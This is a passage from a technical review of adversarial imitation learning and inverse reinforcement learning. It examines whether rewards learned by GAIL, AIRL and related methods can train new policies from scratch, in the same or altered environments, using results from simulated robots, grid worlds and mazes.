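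A simulated robot might start out by falling forwards. The discriminator learns to score leaning poses low, and the policy learns to stay upright. Leaning poses then stop appearing in the discriminator's new training data. If the discriminator were a lookup table, their scores would stay low because no update would change them. But a neural network uses the same weights for every pose, so training it to separate two similar ways of walking can also change its score for leaning. This doesn't affect the in-loop policy, which no longer leans, but a policy trained from scratch starts by falling forwards and may not be penalized for it.

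Fu and colleagues train their discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one to reduce forgetting. Sapora and colleagues store the trajectories of all past policies. They compare this to replacing a no-regret algorithm that updates on the latest round with one that refits to the whole history, which earlier imitation research sometimes found more stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a similar buffer of the 50 most recent batches to learn a reward for a language model's written reasoning.

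The evidence for forgetting is indirect. Fu and colleagues offer it as an explanation but don't test it separately. Sapora and colleagues found that storing old trajectories brought the learned reward closer to the true one on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Forgetting could explain this, but old trajectories also give the discriminator more varied data, which could help even if it had forgotten nothing. A direct test would be to save an early policy's trajectories and score them again with each later discriminator.

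### States the late policy no longer visits

Some states never appear in the discriminator's training data, so its output for those states can be anything. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* points out that the discriminator learns to separate the expert's data from the current policy's data, which is a narrower task than separating the expert's data from everything else.

The loop tends to correct these errors. Suppose the discriminator gives a high score to a strange crouch that the policy has never tried. If the policy starts to crouch, crouching enters the next batch of learner data, and the discriminator learns to score it lower. With a frozen reward, the score stays high, and a new policy that finds the crouch can keep collecting it throughout training.

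A new policy is also more likely to reach such states, because its initial random actions lead to states that a trained policy avoids and an expert never enters. If the reward gives no useful direction there, the new policy may never reach the region where the discriminator is accurate. Sapora and colleagues suspect that this problem gets worse when the in-loop policy settles early on one way of behaving, because the discriminator is then trained on only a narrow range of states, so they periodically reset the policy to random weights.

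### Measurements on a simulated humanoid

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* reports some direct measurements of how a discriminator behaves away from its training data and over time. The discriminator comes from Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a 2021 method that trains simulated humanoids to reproduce recorded human motion. It judges pairs of consecutive states instead of state-action pairs.

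In a walking task, they perturbed the expert's data by increasing amounts and recorded the discriminator's output at several stages of training. On average, the output fell with distance from the expert's data, as a useful reward should. But at any distance, its standard deviation was large compared with its mean, so a policy that moved slightly closer to the expert could receive a lower reward. This supports the coverage explanation, although random perturbations of expert data may not resemble the states that a new policy visits.

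The authors paused the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator, to separate the discriminator's changes from the policy's. The rewards still varied widely across rollouts of the unchanged policy, and their range differed greatly between the three stages. The variance fell as training progressed, which the authors attribute to growing overlap between the policy's data and the expert's. Some of the variance may be harmless, since rollouts start from different poses and a half-trained policy imitates some of them better than others.

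They also tested how easily a discriminator could tell the policy from the expert. After 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, they paused the policy's training and retrained the discriminator. It reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations, and its output on the policy's motions dropped to nearly zero, so the reward was almost constant over everything the policy did. GAIL's reward is also flat at convergence, but that is because the discriminator can no longer tell the policy from the expert.

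These measurements don't cover the final discriminator, which is the reward someone would freeze. The main walking runs used 60 million environment interactions, so if the samples are counted in the same way, the paused-policy experiments cover at most the first sixth of training. The falling variance suggests that the final discriminator may be steadier on the final policy's motions, but it doesn't show that the discriminator is accurate on an untrained policy's motions. The authors did not train a new policy on a frozen AMP discriminator.

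A noisy reward can hurt the in-loop policy too. Fanconi and colleagues compared rewarding only the last token of a written solution with rewarding every token. One model answered 85.8% of school mathematics problems correctly after training with the last-token reward, 38.4% with the every-token reward, and 70.1% after supervised training on the same demonstrations. In some runs, mostly those that rewarded every token, the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues blame classification errors, which affect the policy more when every token receives its own score.

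### The sequence as a curriculum

AMP trains good policies despite its unstable reward. The NEAR method replaces the discriminator with smooth reward functions learned before policy training starts, and the two methods did about equally well overall. Both had an average pose error of 0.51 for walking. NEAR's error was slightly lower for running (0.62 against 0.65), and AMP's was lower for the other four motions. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* leaves open why adversarial methods do so well, but suggests that the constant change in the discriminator's data may offset the problem of perfect discrimination.

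A changing reward could help because a policy needs different guidance at different stages. GAIL's reward, $\log(1+d_E/d_\pi)$, adapts automatically because it depends on how often the expert ($d_E$) and the learner ($d_\pi$) visit each state-action pair. When the learner visits a pair one-twentieth as often as the expert, the reward there is 3.04. It falls to 0.69 when the learner matches the expert's frequency and to 0.41 when the learner visits the pair twice as often as the expert. The reward for the same action in the same state has then fallen by a factor of seven, though the task is unchanged. The sequence of rewards therefore works as a curriculum that emphasises what the policy still does too rarely at each stage.

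The policy accumulates the lessons of this curriculum. In a task with one decision, a standard policy update multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta f_t(a))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $N$ updates,

$$\pi_N(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t=1}^{N}f_t(a)\Big).$$

The final policy depends on the sum of all the rewards, and the frozen reward is only the last term of that sum.

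Suppose the learner from the Left/Right task starts at 50/50 with $\eta=1$ and receives the rewards $x=0.6$, then $0.3$, then $-0.207$. Its chance of going Left rises to 77%, overshoots the expert's 80% to reach 86%, and then falls back to 80%. The last reward favours Right because it corrects the overshoot. A new policy trained on that reward alone would always go Right without an entropy bonus, and would go Left 40% of the time with a bonus of weight 1. With the same bonus, a new policy trained on the sum of the three rewards, 0.693, would match the expert. Adding up the rewards isn't enough when there are many states, because each update depends on the actions' long-term values under the current policy, and those values change as the policy improves.

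*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* measured the logarithm of $d_E/d_\pi$ for the state-action pairs that policies visited while learning to play a simplified Space Invaders. Most values lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, which the authors associate with nearly random play. GAIL's reward is 0.69 at a log-ratio of 0 and 0.13 at −2, so it varied considerably across the behaviour seen in training. These figures combine data from all of training, so they don't show how the reward for any one action changed over time.

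NEAR provides some evidence that a sequence of rewards can help, although its sequence is deliberate rather than adversarial. It starts with a heavily blurred version of the expert's data and moves to sharper versions as the policy improves. For a difficult one-legged pose, the full sequence gave an average error of 0.94, compared with 1.38 for a single blurred reward. Results with the single reward varied widely between runs, and the sequence made little difference to walking or running. The single reward also came from early in the sequence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the last reward would have been enough on its own.

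For adversarial methods, the curriculum explanation is still a conjecture. One could test it by saving every discriminator from a successful run and training two new policies, one on the whole sequence in order and the other on the last discriminator alone. If only the first succeeded, the earlier rewards must have contained something the last one had lost. Even the first policy might fail, however, because each discriminator was trained against the original policy's mistakes, and a new policy may make different ones.

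## Do adversarially learned rewards fail when reoptimised in the same environment?

Adversarially learned rewards have failed in simulated robot tasks when used to train a new policy in the same environment, but researchers have seldom run this test. Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers. In 2020, Ni and colleagues trained a new policy on a reward from AIRL, and in 2024 Sapora and colleagues trained new policies on rewards from a version of GAIL. The new policies did badly in both cases. The GAIL result is stronger evidence because AIRL's in-loop policy, the one trained alongside the reward, had also done badly. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare new methods with GAIL's and AIRL's in-loop policies, and these comparisons give little evidence about whether the rewards can be reused.

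### An AIRL reward on HalfCheetah

Fu and colleagues claimed in 2017 that AIRL's rewards could train new policies even when the environment changed significantly. Three years later, Ni and colleagues ran a simpler test, retraining in the same environment. They used four simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with a front and a back leg. For each robot, they learned a reward from a single expert trajectory, then used soft actor-critic to train a new policy on that reward until the policy converged.

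"f-IRL: Inverse Reinforcement Learning via State Marginal Matching" compares AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL with f-IRL, which adjusts the reward until the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. The table gives each policy's ground-truth return as a fraction of the expert's, and the f-IRL figures are averages over three versions of the method.

| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
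|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | In-loop | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | In-loop | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| AIRL | In-loop | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | Retrained | – | – | −0.03 | – |

AIRL's in-loop policy did so poorly on three of the robots that Ni and colleagues trained a new policy on AIRL's learned reward only for HalfCheetah. There, the in-loop policy scored 2,367 against the expert's 12,259, and the new policy scored below zero. HalfCheetah's true reward function rewards forward speed and penalises effort, so a negative total means that the robot made no useful progress.

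The fall from 0.19 to −0.03 fits the direction that the theory of adversarial training suggests, but it is weak evidence because both ratios are low, so the method had failed before anyone froze the reward. The calculations of what AIRL's reward contains at convergence don't apply to a run that never came close to matching the expert. Ni and colleagues had tuned their soft actor-critic version of AIRL for each robot, adjusting its learning rates and the size of its store of past experience, but couldn't get it to work on the other three.

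Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL were able to pass the test. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, their retrained and in-loop ratios differ by at most 0.08. These ratios are also far above those of a policy that has learned almost nothing, such as AIRL's in-loop policy on Hopper, which earned 49 points with four expert trajectories, compared with the expert's 3,586.

On Ant, retraining beat the in-loop policy for maximum-entropy IRL, with a ratio of 0.79 against 0.54. The in-loop return averaged 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721 over three seeds, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. The in-loop policy may have learned a poor gait from an early version of the reward that the retrained policy was never trained on. The difference could also be chance, since Ni and colleagues give no spread for the retrained policies. With 16 expert trajectories instead of one, the in-loop ratio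 rose to 0.81, about the level retraining had reached with one.

Both successful methods trained the policy for ten episodes before each one-step reward update, starting from the previous policy, rather than running RL to completion. On HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, that is 10,000 environment steps per reward update, compared with 1,000 for AIRL. At least in these tasks, learning a reward that can train a new policy from scratch therefore doesn't require the full computation of a dual method.

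Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, give a reason to expect such rewards to pass. They show that a range of methods without an adversarial game, including a basic form of f-IRL, maximise

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$ with an entropy bonus. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same objective. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is what perfect retraining on the frozen reward would produce, so these methods are in effect optimising their score on the retraining test. GAIL's objective contains only the in-loop policy.

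Their own method, PIRO, limits the size of each reward update so that $\ell$ never falls. This guarantee assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward, which holds only approximately in practice. On simulated robots, they report that PIRO matches or beats earlier methods at imitation and at "reward recovery". Reward recovery is a looser standard than retraining, because a reward can correlate well with the true one and still fail to train a new policy. The claim alone therefore doesn't show how well PIRO's frozen rewards would train one.

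Ni and colleagues didn't retrain robots on GAIL's reward, but they examined it in a small experiment in a square room, where a point starts in one corner and should visit every part of the room equally often. Maximum-entropy IRL and f-IRL learned rewards that rise with distance from the starting corner, which draws a policy outwards. The reward derived from GAIL's discriminator had a different pattern, which Ni and colleagues say doesn't lead to uniform visits. A direct test on robots appeared four years later.

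### A GAIL reward on four robots

In *EvIL*, Sapora and colleagues trained experts on Hopper, Walker, Ant and a simulated humanoid with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. They gave each learner 100 expert trajectories. The learner was based on GAIL and stabilised in two common ways, with a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply and with learning rates that fall during training. Its discriminator received only states, so the learned reward could not depend on the action.

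They then froze the final reward and trained new policies on it with PPO, using five seeds. On Ant, the new policies ended with a negative ground-truth return. A robot that stood still would score above zero, because the standard Ant task gives a small bonus for every step in which the robot stays in a healthy position. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies improved for a while and then levelled off below the expert.

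Sapora and colleagues plot the in-loop policies' training curves beside the returns of the expert and a behavioural clone, but they don't list final returns, so we can't express the gap between the two tests as a ratio like those of Ni and colleagues. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), which used the same simulator, gives a rough idea of how well GAIL's in-loop policy does on Ant. With 10 and 200 expert trajectories, GAIL's policies earned 62% and 88% of what PPO earned when it trained on the true reward. If the in-loop policies in *EvIL* did similarly well, the loop reached most of the expert's performance on Ant but produced a reward that was worse than useless for retraining. This is only an estimate, because the two papers' settings differ.

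The design makes several other explanations unlikely. A shortage of demonstrations can't be the main problem, since maximum-entropy IRL succeeded on Ant with one trajectory, while the GAIL-based learner failed with 100. PPO could also learn from this kind of reward. Sapora and colleagues trained new policies on rewards from IRL++, a modified version of the same learner that keeps old trajectories, averages several discriminators and sometimes resets the policy. Those policies did significantly better with the same simulator, RL algorithm and state-only discriminator, so the difference must come from how the reward was trained.

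It is less clear what was wrong with the plain reward. Bad behaviour may score highest under it, in which case a better RL algorithm would only find that behaviour sooner. Or good behaviour may score highest, but the reward may give so little guidance that PPO gets stuck before finding it. Sapora and colleagues suggest that some of the policies were stuck in a local optimum and might never have left it, however long they trained. One way to tell would be to score the in-loop and retrained policies under the frozen reward. If the retrained policy scored higher but earned less true return, the reward would be overrating bad behaviour. If it scored lower, RL would have failed to optimise the reward.

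Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the plain reward and the true one on Ant. It was −0.02 with a single learner, with a standard error of 0.09, and 0.14 with five learners in parallel. They measured it on states that the learner visited, where a GAIL reward should be nearly flat once the learner resembles the expert. Successful imitation would therefore produce a correlation near zero, so the low values don't necessarily mean that the reward was wrong. They also don't show how the reward scores the clumsy movements of an untrained policy.

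### Failures with a correct reward

GRACE offers examples of both kinds of failure, because its rewards are programs that a person can read. A language model writes reward functions in Python from examples of expert and non-expert states. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate the two, as measured by AIRL's discriminator loss, and the language model then revises them to fix their mistakes.

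Much of the testing took place in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as going to the red ball. Here the non-expert examples came from a randomly initialised agent, and no policy was trained alongside the reward. The policies that PPO later trained on the finished reward programs therefore tested frozen rewards. On 16 of 20 tasks, these policies succeeded at least as often as policies that PPO trained on the true reward for the same number of steps, 10 million.

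On some tasks, training on the learned reward worked much better than training on the true one. When the agent had to open a door in a stated location, it succeeded 100% of the time with the learned reward and 39% with the true reward. The true reward is sparse, while GRACE's programs can reward progress, such as getting closer to the target. A ratio above 1 in a retraining test can therefore come from better shaping.

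A task in which the agent must open two doors in order went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the language model wrote a reward that ignored the order. In another case, the reward was correct but gave so little guidance that the new policy got stuck. After the model rewrote that reward to rise steadily along the expert's trajectories, new policies solved the task every time. A researcher who saw only the retraining result from before the rewrite, and hadn't read the reward's code, could easily have concluded that the method had learned the wrong goal.

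In GRACE, AIRL's loss produced reusable rewards when the non-expert data stayed fixed, which suggests that the loss alone doesn't make rewards fail. The failures in adversarial training may come from training the discriminator against a policy that keeps changing. However, GRACE also replaces the neural network with a short program, which could explain the difference too.

### Comparisons that leave the rewards untested

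Sapora, Hjelm and their co-authors also compared GRACE with GAIL and AIRL on four simulated robots, using five seeds. The table gives each method's mean return divided by that of PPO trained on the true reward.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, 10 expert trajectories | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| GAIL, 200 expert trajectories | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
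| AIRL, 200 expert trajectories | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| GRACE, using GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The paper describes no step in which GAIL's or AIRL's reward was frozen and a new policy trained on it, so their rows are almost certainly in-loop scores. They show that adversarial methods can imitate well, and even do better than GRACE on Humanoid. AIRL reaches 0.92 on Hopper in this paper but only 0.01 in Ni and colleagues' paper, which suggests a problem with the latter's implementation, even allowing for the different simulators and the larger number of demonstrations.

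GRACE's policies train on the reward it produces, while GAIL's and AIRL's policies trained on a whole sequence of rewards. GAIL can therefore score well in such a table even if its final discriminator is useless. A reader could easily mistake the table for a comparison of rewards, since GRACE's stated aim is to recover one.

The same difficulty affects the experiments that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026. Their loop-free method, LFIRL, derives a reward from a model of the expert's actions. They compared it with eight other methods, including AIRL and two diffusion-based versions of GAIL, DRAIL and DIFO. They judged reward quality by retraining with soft actor-critic in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. If they did this for every method, it would be the broadest same-environment test of adversarial rewards so far.

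Their main figure, however, probably shows in-loop policies for the methods other than LFIRL. It plots those methods as curves over the course of training, and LFIRL as a single final score because its reward exists only at the end. For methods that learn from stored data, the horizontal axis counts transitions sampled from the dataset, which fits a run of IRL but would be an odd way to measure a new policy's training on a frozen reward. If so, LFIRL's retrained policy matched or beat most in-loop policies, which is a good result for LFIRL but not evidence against AIRL's reward.

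LFIRL's own scores come from retraining under either reading. New policies reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest. On Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot), new policies earned 0.83, 0.84 and 0.90 of the expert's return when LFIRL used uniformly random actions as the baseline for interpreting the expert's choices. With a different baseline, the ratios were 0.94, 0.81 and 0.66. So even without an adversary, modelling assumptions can change how well a frozen reward trains a new policy.

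### Correlation as a substitute for retraining

Chen and colleagues did compare every method's learned reward with the true one, by calculating the Pearson correlation between them on the same state-action samples. A correlation of 1 means that the two rewards, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Averaged over six tasks, the correlation was 0.77 for LFIRL and 0.66 for AIRL.

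AIRL was fourth out of nine methods. DIFO, at 0.68, and DRAIL, at 0.63, were close to it, and all three scored above several non-adversarial methods, such as IQ-Learn at 0.53. AIRL's correlation ranged from 0.44 in the kitchen to 0.77 in the largest maze. These rewards clearly contain information about the task, whereas Sapora and colleagues found a correlation of about zero for their GAIL-based reward on Ant. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks, methods and samples differ.

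But correlation is a poor predictor of how well a new policy will perform. LFIRL's reward had a correlation of 0.83 in the smallest maze and 0.84 in the largest, while the success rate of its retrained policies fell from 98% to 31%. Some of this fall may have occurred because the larger maze is harder for soft actor-critic under any reward. Training a policy on the true reward in each maze would have shown how much.

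An average over samples can also hide the errors that matter most. A reward that was accurate on 95% of a maze but overrated one dead end would still have a high correlation. A new policy that found the dead end might stay there. *IR³* (2026), which recovers rewards from language models, makes this point and therefore adds a retraining step. Its new policy regained 96–99% of the expert model's improvement over its starting point. For one of the rewards tested, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers to the expert's 48.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

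This is the closest agreement between an expert and a retrained policy in any of these studies, but the test was easier. The new policy began from the same model as the expert, so it could already write fluent text and didn't have to start from random behaviour. The method is also contrastive rather than adversarial, so the result shows that retraining can work well outside robotics, but not how well a GAIL or AIRL reward would do there.

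### How far the failure extends

Theory and experiment both suggest that GAIL's learned rewards fail when reoptimised in the same environment. In the one direct test on robots, new policies trained from scratch on GAIL's reward failed to match the expert on all four robots. IRL++ did better, which links the failure to GAIL's training procedure. Other versions of GAIL with little or no entropy bonus are unlikely to leave a reusable reward, though nobody has shown this across many implementations or outside locomotion.

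The case against AIRL is much weaker. The only AIRL reward tested by retraining in these experiments came from a run in which the in-loop policy earned a fifth of the expert's return. Fu and colleagues reported that new policies could learn from AIRL rewards in altered environments, which would be surprising if those rewards generally failed in the original one. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) warns that adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one, and it adds a term that fits the reward to the true rewards of the demonstrations, where these are available. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to test a reward, but we can't infer from it how often the reward fails.

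Other work retrains policies on adversarial rewards but changes the environment at the same time. For example, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) trains policies on recovered rewards under perturbed dynamics. Ovinnikov et al. argue that a reward learned from several experts can absorb accidental features of those experts' behaviour. If a new policy fails, the cause could be the changed dynamics, the original reward or both. Training a policy on the same frozen reward in the original environment would separate these causes with little extra work.

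Both direct tests also used state-only rewards, so they left out the case where retraining on AIRL's reward should be easiest. If AIRL's $f$ is allowed to depend on the action and training converges, retraining on $f$ at a temperature of 1 should reproduce the expert. A researcher could test this on robots where AIRL's in-loop policy does well, such as Humanoid with 200 expert trajectories. If the new policy failed even there, the likely reason would be that $f$ was accurate only near the states that the final in-loop policy visited.

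## Does a learned reward still work when the environment changes?

Successful retraining in the original environment doesn't show that a reward will work in another one. New policies trained on AIRL's rewards have crossed a rearranged maze and made a disabled robot crawl forward, but in other tasks they failed when they started from unfamiliar positions. Transfer depends largely on whether the reward is a function of the state alone and on how much of the environment the demonstrations covered.

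### How harmless shaping becomes misleading

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a hall and two rooms. A robot in the hall can take the left door to a charging room or the right door to a flooded room. From either room it can only return to the hall. Each step in the charging room earns 1, each step in the flooded room earns −1, and each step in the hall earns 0, so the best policy always goes left.

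Shape this reward with a potential of 1 for the charging room, −1 for the flooded room and 0 for the hall, ignoring discounting. The shaped reward pays the robot when it chooses a door instead of when it is in a room:

| Reward | Left door | Right door | Step in charging room | Step in flooded room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shaped | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A round trip gets the same total under both rewards, so retraining in this building gives the same policy. Suppose someone then swaps the two rooms. The true reward is now higher for the right door, but the shaped reward still gives 1 for the left door. A new policy trained on the shaped reward would walk into the flooded room on every trip.

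The shaped reward fails because it is a table of states and actions, which records where each door used to lead. Shaping calculated from the room the robot actually enters would still be harmless after the swap, because shaping based on the actual next state never changes the optimal policy. Fu and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under all dynamics.

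### AIRL's transfer theorem

A state-only reward has a single number for the hall, so it can't give one door a higher value than the other, but it can still be wrong. Suppose a method learns 2 for the hall, −1 for the charging room and −3 for the flooded room. Round trips still earn 1 and −1, so the best policy in the original building is unchanged. If the robot can later wait in the hall, it earns 2 per step by waiting and never leaves, although waiting earns nothing under the true reward.

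Fu and colleagues rule out such cases with a decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If one state is linked to a second, and the second to a third, the first is also linked to the third. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. In the original building, the two rooms are linked because the hall leads to both, but no state leads to both the hall and a room, so the condition fails. If the robot can wait in the hall, then the hall leads to itself and both rooms, and the condition holds.

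AIRL's learned function has the form $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is the reward part and $h$ the shaping part. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the decomposability condition holds and AIRL has reached its optimum. Then

$$g(s)=r(s)+\text{constant},\qquad h(s)=V^*(s)+\text{constant}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that $f$ equals the expert's advantage at the optimum, which gives

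$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

Moving the terms in $s'$ to one side shows that $h(s')-V^*(s')$ depends only on $s$, so it has the same value for every state that can follow $s$. The links between states extend this equality to all states, so $h$ and $V^*$ differ by a constant, and so do $g$ and $r$.

The leftover constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but like GAIL's constant reward, it can change the optimal policy if the robot can end an episode early.

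The theorem also depends on transitions being deterministic. Suppose that one state leads to itself or to either of two dead ends with equal probability, whatever the robot does. All three states are linked, but the robot's choices have no effect, so the rewards can't be inferred from its behaviour. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these transition probabilities as a counterexample to the decomposability condition.

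### The random tasks, the maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested transfer on their random 16-state tasks by drawing new transition probabilities and finding the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed as well as the one from the true reward. The policy from the state-action reward did only marginally better than choosing actions at random. At AIRL's optimum, a state-action reward only reflects the expert's choices under the old transitions, and those choices need not be good under the new ones.

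In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The path around the wall was on the left during reward learning and on the right afterwards. Only new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action reward encouraged the old route, which was blocked.

The third test changed the robot's body. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an ant that ran sideways on four legs, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. This policy earned an average return of 130.3 over five runs, 41% of the 315.5 earned by a policy trained on the true reward.

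The simplicity of the reward, as well as the theorem, may help explain these results. In the maze and ant tasks, AIRL's reward part was a linear function, while the shaping part was a neural network. A linear reward has little capacity to encode the last policy's mistakes. Fu and colleagues don't compare it with a neural-network reward, so we can't tell how much using a linear reward helped.

Limiting the reward to the state can reduce performance when transfer isn't needed. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained alongside the reward scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with the expert's 1,811. The difference was small on Swimmer.

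Ni and colleagues repeated the ant test with f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL. Their results differ little from AIRL's:

| What was moved to the disabled ant | Fu and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 315.5 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL's reward | – | 145.5 |
| f-IRL's reward | – | 141.1 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 | −29.9 |

The two papers report different scores for GAIL, probably because of a copying error. In Fu and colleagues' results, −29.9 is GAIL's score in the maze, not on the ant. Ni and colleagues probably took their AIRL and true-reward figures from the same source, because both match exactly. Their own version of AIRL earned nothing on the ordinary ant, so it could hardly have learned a reward that trains a policy to score 130.3 on the disabled one. If they did copy these figures, the table compares policies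 trained with different RL algorithms, and the gap of 11 to 15 points between AIRL and the other two methods means little.

The GAIL row also comes from a different test, because both papers ran GAIL's finished policy on the disabled ant without further training but used the other methods' rewards to train new policies there. A policy trained with four working legs would probably fail with two, whichever method produced it. The comparison therefore shows the value of retraining after a change, but not whether GAIL's reward is worse than AIRL's.

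### Disputes about which RL algorithm to use

Later studies often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, even with soft actor-critic (SAC) in place of the original RL algorithm. Zhang, Liu and their co-authors argue that SAC causes the problem. It made AIRL's in-loop policies learn faster and imitate better than PPO did on four simulated robots. But SAC also adds an entropy bonus, which the learned reward has to offset if the expert was not maximising entropy too. They derive

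$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]-f(s)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(a'\mid s')],$$

where $f$ is here an arbitrary function of the state. The last term is a penalty for moving to states where the policy acts randomly. Since the policy depends on the original dynamics, the penalty can be misleading in a new environment.

The paper contrasts SAC with PPO, which it says has no entropy term. But AIRL's training reward already contains an entropy bonus, so SAC adds a second one. Counting the bonus twice may therefore explain the difference better than having one.

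Their remedy is to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC. They tested it on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one of which doubled the length of its legs. With five seeds per task, the combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward in every case. Rewards learned with SAC did badly whether SAC or PPO trained the new policy, which suggests that the rewards were at fault.

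Zhang, Liu and colleagues also froze the reward at six points late in training, five of them chosen at random, and all six worked well, so the success didn't depend on picking a lucky version. It is less clear which function they froze. Their written algorithm passes on AIRL's whole training reward, which would be zero everywhere at convergence if it included the old policy's probabilities.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) recommend the same combination in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but for a different reason. SAC learns partly from data that earlier versions of the policy collected, and they argue that this makes updates noisier and the recovered reward less accurate. Their calculation corrects for the difference between the old and current policies with importance weights, which standard SAC doesn't use. Adding a second entropy bonus to PPO could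 help separate the two explanations, because if the resulting reward transferred badly, old data couldn't be the cause.

Both papers also replace the decomposability condition with a condition on a matrix. Let $P$ contain the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. They require

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1.$$

This holds when the policy ends up circulating within the same group of states wherever it starts. For environments whose transition probabilities are unknown, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou treat every possible set of probabilities as equally likely and show that the condition holds with high probability as the number of states grows.

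This result doesn't establish that rewards transfer, because the rank condition isn't sufficient. The hall and its two rooms satisfy it, yet the learned reward of 2, −1 and −3 fails once the robot can wait. The proof is circular because it covers only the case where the learned and true rewards don't differ. The random environments are also unrealistic, since almost any state can lead to any other in one step, while a walking robot can reach only nearby poses.

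### New starting points and goals

An environment can also change while its dynamics stay the same. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested rewards from new starting points and with new goals. Its method judges a reward by the policy it produces. It updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce that distance.

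In the simplest task used by Szot and colleagues, a point has five steps to reach a goal at the centre of a square. The four demonstrations form an X. For each method, they report scores for the in-loop policy and two retrained policies, one of the few direct comparisons of all three tests. Scores are squared distances from the goal, so lower is better.

| Method | In-loop policy | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
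|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In this experiment, AIRL's reward worked for retraining a policy in the same environment, unlike the AIRL reward that Ni and colleagues tested on HalfCheetah. The reward from this experiment did much worse from new starting points, although that average is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.78 over three seeds. Guided cost learning, an earlier maximum-entropy method, produced the best in-loop policy but the worst retrained policies, so an in-loop score can be misleading even without a GAIL-style discriminator.

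AIRL's reward was high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere, so a policy that started between the arms had little to guide it. The policy didn't find the goal in 5 million steps, but after 15 million its squared distance fell to 0.08. The reward peaked in nearly the right place, but whether it passed depended on how many steps the policy trained for.

Szot and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals within a cube 0.2 metres wide, using 100 demonstrations. New policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded in 96% of attempts with the same distribution of goals. The next table shows success rates when the goals came from larger cubes.

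| Width of the cube | AIRL reward, retrained | AIRL policy, moved | GAIL policy, moved | BC-IRL reward, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 96% | 89% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.40 m | 94% | 57% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.55 m | 34% | 38% | 37% | 76% |

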